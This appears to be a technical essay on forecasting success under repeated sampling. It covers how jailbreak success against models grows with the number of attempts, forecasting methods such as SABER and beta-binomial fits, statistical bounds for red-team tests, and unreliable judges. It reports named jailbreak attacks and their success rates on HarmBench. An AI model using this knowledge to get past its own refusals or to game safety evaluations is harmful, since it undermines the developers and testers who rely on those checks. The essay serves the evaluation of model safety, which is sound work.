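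Correlation is an unlikely explanation for Brown and colleagues' results, because they drew each answer independently. But an average curve alone can't distinguish correlated attempts from unequal cases, because early failures predict later ones across a set of unequal cases even when the attempts at each case are independent. Suppose somebody picks a case at random from the Beta set in the worked example, without knowing its p. The first attempt has a 33% chance of success. If the first ten attempts fail, the case is probably a hard one, and the chance for the next attempt drops to 4.3%. After 100 failures it is 0.5%. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to look at the order of successes and failures within single cases.

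### What the exponent describes

The derivation doesn't depend on what counts as a success. The similarity between the curves shows that both test sets contained cases on which the models rarely succeeded, in roughly the proportions a power law requires. It isn't evidence that failing at algebra and refusing to help with a crime have a common cause inside the model.

The exponent depends on the cases, the model and the way of making attempts, because p does. The worked example shows how sensitive it is to the choice of cases. If a developer removed the hardest tenth of the Beta set, which is every case with p below 1%, the single-attempt score would rise only from 33% to 37%. But the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts would drop from 2.8% to less than one in a million, and the curve would no longer follow a power law.

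Adding a few hard cases has the opposite effect, though it may not be visible at first. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unsolved share that is the sum of two power laws, a large one with a high exponent and a small one with a low exponent. The large one dominates at small k, but the small one eventually determines the exponent. Suppose that 90% of the cases have p spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that b = 1, and the other 10% follow a Beta distribution with b = 0.2. The harder group makes up 16% of the unsolved cases after one attempt, 80% after 100 and 99% after 10,000. The exponent for the whole set therefore approaches 0.2, even though only 10% of the cases come from the harder group.

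Training can also change the exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studied a simple linear model for which the exponent can be calculated. The exponent is the smaller of two numbers. One rises as more training data reduces the model's own errors, and the other is a fixed limit that reflects how unpredictable the hardest answers are. More data therefore makes the curve steeper up to the limit, beyond which the failure rate still falls but the slope stays the same. Levi found similar behaviour in simulations and in two tests with real data, one on images that people label differently and one on grade-school mathematics. The result fits the rise in b from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, though those models differ in size, not in amount of training data.

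The exponent also doesn't apply to any single request. For an attacker who wants one particular answer, the chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially at a rate set by that request's own p, which may be much faster or slower than the average curve. Two models with the same exponent could even refuse entirely different requests, since b depends on how many hard cases there are, not which ones.

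### Would any mixture have looked the same?

The theorems reduce the question about curves to why so many test sets have a hard tail of this shape. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that one reason is benchmark design, since people who write test sets aim for a spread of difficulty and avoid problems that are all too easy or all too hard. They also suggest that selection may play a part, because a striking pattern like a power law attracts more attention from researchers than an irregular curve does.

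Good design and selection are both plausible explanations, but neither explains much on its own. Good design would account for a spread of difficulty, but an even spread of success rates down to zero would give an exponent of 1, well above the fitted values. The low exponents suggest that many of the problems were too hard for the small Pythia models, and that the commercial models had learned to refuse many of the requests almost every time. Both original studies reported models that didn't fit the pattern, but selection could still have influenced which experiments other researchers noticed and followed up.

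A more sceptical view is that almost any wide mixture of difficulties would have produced curves like these. Hutter found that even when the frequencies of the examples fall off much more steeply than a power law, the learning curve is still a power law, with an exponent of 1. He called such curves universal "in some weak sense". *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) compares models of learning in animals, factories and neural networks. Three different mechanisms, one of them an average over unequal rates, give curves of the same shape, so Novikov concludes that you can't tell from a curve how the learner works inside. In Novikov's model, the shape mainly reflects how often the learner meets each situation.

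Taken literally, the sceptical view is too strong. A mixture with a minimum p ends in exponential decay, and the bell-shaped spread of log p that Biroli fitted gives an exponent that keeps rising slowly. But these differences show up only at large enough k, and over a limited range a very crude mixture can pass for a power law. Suppose a test set has just five kinds of case:

| Share of cases | Chance per attempt (p) |
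|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 1% |
| 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 6.25% | 0.01% |
| 6.25% | 0.001% |

The unsolved share is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, like a power law with an exponent of 0.3, although the set has no cases with p below 0.001%. With 128 or 159 cases and at most 10,000 attempts, the 2024 experiments would have struggled to distinguish this set from one with a true power-law tail. But at a million attempts, extending the straight line would predict that about 2% of cases remain unsolved, while the true share is about 0.0003%.

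## How well does a small test predict a large budget?

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as a determined attacker, so they often have to estimate the success rate at 1,000 or 10,000 attempts from about 100 per case. The estimate depends mostly on the cases where all 100 attempts failed, which are the cases the tester knows least about.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose all 100 of an evaluator's independent attempts at one harmful request fail. That rules out a high p but not a low one. The standard 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean test has a probability of exactly 5%:

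(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 100 the bound is about 3%, and a request with p = 3% would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. The clean test therefore doesn't rule out near-certain success for an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts. In general, after n clean attempts, the chance of success within k attempts could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

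| Clean attempts at one request | Upper bound on p | Highest chance of success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 28,434 | 0.01% | 10% |

Showing that the risk of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is below 10% therefore takes about 28,000 attempts without a success. Doing this for each of HarmBench's 159 requests would take about 4.5 million attempts.

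Many tests send different prompts once each, in which case the same formula bounds the average p instead of the p of any one request. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero harmful answers to the 520 prompts in a test set called AdvBench would put an upper bound of 0.57% on the average. This bound is little help in predicting how often an attacker who can retry will succeed, because that also depends on how p varies between requests.

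A test that finds no harmful answers is stronger evidence against a high rate of harm than against a low one. If a model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, a test of 520 prompts would find none only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result would be strong evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of 0.1%, the test would find none 59% of the time, and at half that rate, 77% of the time. Because these two chances are so close, a clean result would hardly help a developer show that a new model had half the old one's 0.1% rate.

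The bound also requires independent attempts. Kaur counts an expert's series of 100 prompts as a single trial if each prompt builds on the last refusal. Readers can't always work out the number of trials from published results. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to Claude 2, one of its early models, produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% doesn't establish that there were no successes if the report gives neither the number of attempts nor a rule for rounding.

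All these bounds use only the request's own failures. If the request belongs to a test set, we can make a sharper estimate by using the results on the other requests to judge how common hard ones are. In the Beta set described earlier, where b is 0.5, a request that has failed 100 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,000 attempts. If b were 0.16, the chance would be about 32%.

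### Extending a straight line

The oldest forecasting method assumes that the power law holds. Taking logarithms of both sides of −log(success) = a·k^(−b) gives

log(−log(success)) = log(a) − b·log(k)

so the curve becomes a straight line with slope −b. The tester estimates success for values of k up to n, fits a line and extends it. Hughes and colleagues made their forecasts, described earlier, with such a line.

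Kazdan and colleagues have four objections to fitting a line this way. First, the points all come from the same attempts, and for any one problem with both successes and failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others, so 100 points aren't 100 independent observations. Second, some points are much more reliable than others, but an ordinary fit weights them equally. Third, some test sets don't follow a power law. Fourth, others follow one only at large k, beyond the range of the test.

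The last problem is the hardest to notice, because the line can fit the available data well and still be wrong at larger budgets. In the mixed test set from the previous section, a harder group with b = 0.2 makes up a tenth of the cases. A line through the set's results at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that 0.45% of cases will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is about 1.5%.

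When Kazdan and colleagues tested the line on real data, it did very badly, often predicting success rates above 100%. Their comparison probably makes the method look worse than it is. As they write the equation, they fit the line to log(success), not log(−log(success)), whereas predictions from the formula that Brown's and Hughes's teams used can never exceed 100%.

### Fitting the spread of difficulty

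Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of p across the test set, then calculated the average success rate from it. 100 attempts can't distinguish a p of 0.1% from a p of 0.001%, since both will usually produce no successes. But the tester still knows how many cases had no successes, so the team sorted cases into bins by measured success rate, with all the zeros in the lowest bin, and chose the distribution that best matched the number of cases in each bin.

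On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error in b was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's. The straight-line fit needed between 100 and 10,000 times as many samples to be as accurate.

Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers. In the later one, Kazdan and colleagues argue that the earlier method of sorting cases into bins puts too much weight on very low values of p, which makes its forecasts of success at large k too low. They dropped the bins and used the beta-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes when p itself comes from a Beta distribution. The tester chooses the two Beta parameters that make the observed counts most probable. A case with no successes in 1,000 attempts then counts as stronger evidence of difficulty than one with none in 10.

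Because this method allows different numbers of attempts per case, the tester can also make more attempts at the hard ones. Learning whether an easy case has a p of 25% or 75% doesn't help a forecast for 1,000 attempts, since the model will solve it either way. Kazdan and colleagues always made the next attempt at the case with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts.

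In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues spread 256 attempts over 64 problems and forecast success at 1,000 attempts. The typical error was about 17 percentage points with bins and 0.4 points with the beta-binomial fit. Concentrating attempts on the hard problems reduced these errors to about 5 and 0.2 points. The simulation favoured the new method because the true values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a Beta distribution. On the mathematics, programming and jailbreak data from the 2024 experiments, the beta-binomial forecasts were still the closest to the measured rates. The researchers say it was hard to tell how much of that improvement came from how the attempts were divided among the problems.

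### SABER

Feng and colleagues used the same beta-binomial fit to forecast jailbreaks, in a method they call SABER. They added a step that makes the forecast less dependent on the fit. If the share of unbroken requests is roughly C·k^(−b) for large k, then dividing its value at k by its value at n removes the constant C:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/k)^b

The test supplies ASR@n directly, so the fitted distribution has to provide only the exponent.

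Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and the fitted exponent b is 0.4. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts multiplies the 40% of requests still unbroken by (1/100)^0.4, or about 0.16, which leaves 6.3%. The forecast success rate is therefore about 94%. It would be 90% with b = 0.3 and 96% with b = 0.5.

The naive alternative is the shortcut described earlier, which substitutes c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. In this example it would predict 60% at 10,000 attempts, the same as at 100. Any request with at least one success has a measured rate of 1% or more, so the formula predicts that it will almost certainly succeed within 10,000 attempts. If a request had no successes in the test, the predicted chance is zero however many attempts the attacker makes.

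Feng and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests, drew 100 of those attempts at random, and used them to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. With the classifier supplied with HarmBench as the judge, SABER missed by 1.66 percentage points on average and the naive method by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.)

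| Attack | Target | Measured at 1,000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text variation | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random text variation | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

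The fitted exponents explain why the ranking of attacks can reverse, as it did when random variation overtook ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini by the 15th attempt. With this judge, the fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random variation. But random variation had an exponent of 0.37, compared with only 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so its remaining failures declined much faster with more attempts.

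SABER is clearly better than the naive method, but the average error makes it look more precise than it is. In half of the 12 combinations, the true success rate was above 97%, which left little room for an error in percentage points. Jailbreak-R1 left 1.3% of requests to Llama unbroken, but SABER predicted 3.6%, nearly three times as many. The test also covered only a tenfold increase in attempts.

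SABER's forecast was also too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, which should worry a defender because a low forecast understates the risk. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to future work. One possible cause is that real exponents rise with the number of attempts, which would make a forecast with a fixed b too low.

### What the attempts alone can settle

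The forecast in the worked example would be far less certain without an assumption about the shape of the distribution. An ASR@100 of 60% is compatible with anything from 60% to almost 100% at 10,000 attempts. The rate would stay at 60% if the unbroken 40% of requests can never succeed, and would reach almost 100% if every request has the same p, about 0.9%. The number of successes on each request narrows this range, but n limits how much.

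*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows how the number of attempts per case limits what a test can predict. With one attempt per case, a tester learns only the average p. Two attempts also reveal the average of p², because that is the probability that both succeed, and n attempts reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which expands into powers of p up to p^k, so for k greater than n the forecast requires averages that the test didn't measure. Adding more cases makes the known averages more precise but, except under special conditions, doesn't supply the missing ones.

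Singh and Singh show how much this can matter with two artificial test sets. In one, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, p takes a limited number of values, chosen by a classical rule for approximating integrals. With 64 attempts per case, each possible number of successes occurs exactly as often in one set as in the other, so no test of that depth could distinguish them, however many cases it had. The rule needs 33 values of p to achieve this, the lowest about 0.13%. After 10,000 attempts, about one case in 10,000 remains unsolved in the first set, as a power law would predict. In the second set, the unsolved share falls exponentially, and fewer than one case in 100 million remains.

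Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data, which has 10,000 attempts per problem, to calculate the range of results that a test with fewer attempts would allow. They assumed unlimited problems of the same kind, to remove ordinary sampling noise. With 16 attempts per problem for the smaller Llama 3 on MATH, the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts could be anywhere between 0.09% and 17%. With 64 attempts, the range shrinks to between 6.6% and 6.8%, and the measured value is 6.7%. So a modest increase in attempts per problem can be enough to forecast the result at 1,000 attempts, at least when sampling noise isn't a problem.

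They also checked the beta-binomial forecast from 64 attempts, which gave an unsolved share of 8.7% for the same model on MATH, a third above their estimate of 6.6%. For the larger Llama 3 on GSM8K, it gave 0.001%, far below the estimate of 0.21%. In that test set, 126 of the 127 problems had a success rate above 20%, and the other had 13 successes in 10,000 attempts. A smooth Beta curve fitted to the 126 easy problems assigns almost no probability to a success rate that low.

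In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated the exponent most accurately with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. That is a good way to divide a fixed number of attempts if the Beta distribution is right, but 10 attempts per request can't test that assumption beyond k = 10. A tester who wants to check it needs to make many more attempts at some requests, and the hardest ones are the most informative. The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' own statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations.

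### Does the exponent stay fixed?

Two groups dispute the power law itself, for different reasons. At the Kempner Institute, Indranil Halder, Annesya Banerjee and Cengiz Pehlevan found that an adversarial string added to the prompt can change the form of the curve. Without the string, the share of unbroken requests fell roughly as a power law. With it, the share fell faster and fitted a formula with an extra exponential factor:

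share unbroken ≈ C · k^(−b) · e^(−μk)

The new constant μ is close to the lowest p that any request can have. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the formula reduces to the power law. A strong enough attack gives even the safest requests some minimum chance of success, so μ is positive, and the exponential factor dominates once k is well above 1/μ. The team saw this change in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo 4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack.

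A small test could easily miss such a minimum. In the worked example for SABER, a μ of 0.1% would reduce the unbroken share by only about 10% over the first 100 attempts. By 10,000 attempts, it would reduce the forecast unbroken share from 6.3% to about 0.0003%.

Biroli argues that there is no fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, borrowed from the physics of glass, a harmful answer has to get over a barrier that depends partly on the request and partly on the random variation of the prompt. Averaged over the variations, the barrier E is the negative logarithm of p and follows a bell curve across requests. The tail of hard requests eventually thins out faster than any power of p, so the exponent keeps rising as k grows.

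For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the five open models Biroli tested, the barrier has a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so p is about 1.2% for a typical request and about 0.04% for one two standard deviations harder. Biroli's formula then gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. Between those two points, the unbroken share falls from 37% to 0.4%. Extending the slope at 100 attempts as a straight line on a log-log plot would have predicted 3.7% at 10,000.

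Biroli then compared forecasts for up to 10,000 attempts with the measured results. Measured in the base-10 logarithm of the unbroken share, Biroli's law had an error of 0.09 on both models, which means it was off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta fit had errors of 0.22 on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.29 on the 7-billion one, or factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Biroli's law also did better than the Beta fit when Biroli fitted it to half the prompts and predicted the other half, using stricter definitions of harm.

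This is good evidence against a fixed exponent for these models, but it doesn't show that 100 attempts per request are enough. With 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, the forecast used 30,000 answers per prompt, more than the 10,000 attempts it was predicting. On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy differed only when the share of prompts still unbroken fell below one in 1,000, which is less than one prompt in a test set of 400.

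The five models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters. Larger commercial models could have a different spread of barriers, or one that isn't a bell curve. In most of the experiments, Biroli added noise to the prompt, which requires access to the model's weights. All the prompts were in English, and the two automatic judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

Biroli and the Kempner team also disagree about what causes the exponential fall at large k. Any finite test set ends with such a fall once only its hardest case is left, and Biroli thinks this could account for the change that the Kempner team reported. If so, adding requests should delay the fall, because a larger set will usually contain a harder request. If the attack has instead given every request a minimum p, the fall should begin at about the same k however large the set is. In Biroli's data, it came later in larger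 sets. This doesn't rule out a minimum p in the Kempner experiments, because an adversarial string optimised to weaken refusals may raise the lowest p in a way that random noise doesn't.

### Requests that never succeed

None of these smooth curves covers requests with a p of exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so a true zero usually comes from something outside the model, such as a filter that blocks every harmful answer to a given request. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to cover such requests. If a share π of requests can never succeed, the attack success rate levels off at 1 − π. In the worked example, if 10% of requests were impossible and the rest still had an exponent of 0.4, the forecast at 10,000 attempts would drop from 94% to 85%.

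The difficulty is estimating π. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a test set in which half the problems had a p of 30% and the other half were impossible. When they spread the attempts evenly, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was too high, because a short run of failures looks the same whether a problem is hard or impossible. Concentrating the attempts on the problems not yet solved quickly corrected the forecast. That works if the solvable problems are all this easy, but a real test set may contain problems with values of p all the way down to the smallest the tester could measure.

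The larger Llama 3 failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in Brown and colleagues' data. Singh and Singh compared two ways of estimating the success rate on these problems. One uses the measured rate of zero, and the other adds half a success to each problem's count, a standard correction that gives these problems a success rate of about 0.005% per attempt. The two methods give similar results at 1,000 attempts, with 71% of all the problems unsolved under the first and 68% under the second. At 100,000 attempts, all 87 would remain unsolved under the first method, but fewer than one would be expected to under the second.

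## When does one success in many attempts count?

The formula for k attempts assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, that the scoring is always correct, and that no attempt is a copy of another. These assumptions usually hold when a computer checks proofs, but they often fail for harmful requests, because a judge has to decide what counts as harmful and the person asking may not know whether the answer is right.

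### Finding the right answer

Brown and colleagues used an answer key to check the smaller Llama 3's repeated attempts at MATH problems. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose by more than 15 points between 100 and 10,000 attempts, to 98.44%. The team also tried to choose an answer without the key, either by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, which is a model trained to grade answers. The method that gained most from the extra attempts went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%. After 10,000 attempts, the model had almost always produced a correct answer, but these methods failed to select it for most problems.

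A proof checker can identify a correct answer among many attempts, and so can a thorough set of tests for a program, but many sets of tests aren't thorough. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, ran programs that had passed HumanEval's tests through a much larger set. Programs written by weaker models failed more often. Retrying can't fix this, because a program that passes is just as likely to be wrong however many attempts it took. For some weak models, the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts would have let those models match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

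Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this limit. Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, and a the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted. If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, then

chance that the chosen answer is correct = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^k)

As the number of attempts k grows, the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. The limit is 92% on a problem that the model solves in 10% of attempts, 50% if it solves the problem in 1% of attempts, and 9% if it does so in 0.1%. Extra attempts raise coverage mainly on hard problems, where an accepted answer is also most likely to be wrong.

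Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. On one mathematics test, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote lowers the limit if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. It did so on the mathematics test but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Accepting a wrong answer can also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty program that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because the problems still unsolved by then were mostly hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be faulty. When the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

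### What an attacker can recognise

An attacker can easily see whether a model has refused, but it can be harder to tell whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks for a program can run it to check. A novice who asks how to make something dangerous may be unable to judge the answer, and testing it by trial is slow, expensive and risky.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request on 1% of attempts, and 40% of its answers are right. A thousand attempts produce about ten answers, of which about four are right. An attacker who can test the answers has a 98% chance of finding a correct one, but an attacker who can't test them and picks one at random has a 40% chance, which further attempts won't raise. Picking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than it repeats any one mistake.

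For the second attacker, ASR@k measures the chance of getting an answer. The chance of getting a useful answer may be much lower, especially if incomplete answers count as successes, as they did for Hughes and colleagues.

How good are the answers that jailbreaks produce? Judging a dangerous answer takes expertise that few graders have, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers instead. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, either by instruction or by extra training, and they also reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which set off a model's existing safeguards. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost, counting only the attempts on which the model gave an answer:

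jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Some jailbreaks caused almost no loss of accuracy, while one reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. The loss had no clear connection with the success rate, so two attacks that got past the safeguards equally often could give answers of very different quality. With the reworded problems, two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy on that model was 26%.

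A high jailbreak tax would help defenders, but newer evidence suggests that the tax is shrinking as models become more capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The loss was larger on questions that needed reasoning (21.8% on the most demanding test) than on those that mainly needed recall (12.0% on the least demanding). The researchers advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release.

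Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size when they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The two results may differ because most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study disguised the request, and the stronger Claude models were better at understanding it anyway.

The low figure for Opus comes from five multiple-choice tests, and choosing among given answers is easier than writing out a working procedure. In a preliminary test on a task that required many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the one with the best score, so their figures describe a skilled attacker better than a novice.

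Even so, the advice seems right. The gap between finding an answer and recognising it matters less as models improve. If a jailbroken model is right 95% of the time, the attacker can usually use its first answer without checking it.

### False alarms add up

Each additional attempt is another chance for the judge to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 1,000 attempts, even if every response is harmless. The table shows the score a test would report if no attempt truly succeeded.

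| Attempts | 0.01% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | Blind guess among four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

False alarms also change the shape of the curve. If a judge catches every real success but wrongly flags a fixed 0.1% of failed attempts, the share of cases that appear unbroken after k attempts is the true share multiplied by 0.999^k. In the Beta set from the earlier worked example, 0.89% of cases remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but with this judge only about 0.00004% would appear unbroken, which hides almost all of the hard tail. The factor 0.999^k has the same form as the exponential factor that the Kempner team found under attack, so a researcher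 who sees that shape needs to rule out the judge as its cause.

Biroli had people check 500 responses without seeing the labels from two automatic judges. Only 14% of the responses that one judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the other. The first judge had flagged 4.4% of all responses and the second 0.3%. If the checked responses are typical, about 3.8% of all responses were false alarms from the first judge. If spread evenly over the prompts, these would make 98% of prompts look broken within 100 attempts. The second judge's false alarms would do so for about 6% of prompts within 100 attempts and 47% within 1,000. False alarms probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower these figures.

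The first judge supplied the labels for Biroli's main results, including the finding that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 remained unbroken on the smaller Qwen model after a few hundred attempts. That judge may have flagged many more responses than were actually harmful. The drift in the exponent is better supported because it also appeared with the stricter labels.

Judges can also miss harm. In the same audit, 3% of the responses that both judges passed were harmful (uncertainty range 1% to 9%). Since the judges passed about 95% of all responses, they probably missed more harmful responses than they caught.

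A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), found the same weakness in other judges. It has 6,642 human labels for responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) The paper also reports that four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. They would look better in ordinary use, because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But a test with thousands of attempts per request depends on the doubtful responses that remained.

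Correcting for false alarms lowered success rates most for the random text variation that Hughes and colleagues introduced. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their own figures by using human review.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. That works if each request has one flag. If a request has several, only one needs to be right. With a precision of 22%, one flag means a 22% chance that the model gave harmful help, and five raise it to 71% if the judge's mistakes are independent. The paper therefore advises testers to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less when the same feature of a request misleads the judge every time.

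Even the human labels don't measure whether an answer was useful, because the labellers counted any attempt to comply as harmful, including instructions that wouldn't have worked.

### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets 94% of the questions right at least once in ten attempts. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which introduces a training method for reasoning models, excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparison.

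With one attempt per question, a tester can correct for guessing. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art, subtracts the score expected from guessing and rescales the rest, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. For a question with m options:

adjusted score = (score − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

The same approach fails with many attempts. After ten attempts at four-option questions, guessing alone scores 94.4%, so a model that knows nothing scores less than six points below a perfect one.

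One remedy is to require more than one success. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes asking each question several times and requiring consistently correct answers. With five options and ten attempts, a model guessing at random gets at least one answer right 89% of the time, but six or more right only 0.6% of the time.

*Beyond Pass@k* turns this idea into a general measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Its main example is a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, a model without special training in reasoning solved every problem at least once, but random guessing among those values would have done the same. On a harder version of the set, the same model beat the specially trained ones when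 given many attempts, but its score fell sharply when a problem counted only if the model solved it on at least 2.5% of attempts.

The two measures are closely related. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 100, about 63% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the score depends mostly on whether the model ever succeeds and very little on how reliably.

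In safety tests, a high threshold would miss the rare successes that repeated sampling is meant to find. A model that finds a working exploit in 1% of attempts has a Cover@20% of zero, but an attacker who can recognise the exploit needs it only once. A better choice is a task whose answer nobody could plausibly guess, such as a working program or a formal proof. If the test has to be multiple choice, the threshold should be just above the guessing rate.

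Another approach is to check the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. A lucky guess should then fail, if the judge really checks the reasoning.

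CoT-Pass@k is meant to count a success only when both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) conclude that it mostly doesn't check the reasoning. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems and left the final answer alone. Three AI judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. Two of the judges became much stricter only when the final answer was wrong, which an answer key would have caught anyway. On older models, CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points below ordinary pass@k on average, but on newer ones the difference was only 4.1 points.

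### When two attack rates can be compared

Comparing attack success rates can be meaningless if they were measured with different values of k or different judges. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a fair comparison requires that both rates describe the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately.

Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack got 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older one got a single attempt. With 392 attempts, any request with at least a 1% chance of success per attempt (p) has at least a 98% chance of succeeding once or more, so the published numbers can't show which attack is better.

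Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works alone. Another study had tried 17 jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, an early open model, with about 50 attempts per request. The best jailbreak worked on 88% of requests, and most worked on fewer than 60%. When Chouldechova's team sent the original requests 50 times each at a high temperature, without a jailbreak, 83% of them succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a jailbreak that does no better than plain repetition adds complexity without making the attack more successful.

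Many of those requests were also harmless. The set included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, and of ten requests about political activity, the team found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answers such questions is behaving properly, so the 83% shows how strong a baseline repetition is but is a poor measure of how dangerous Llama 2 was.

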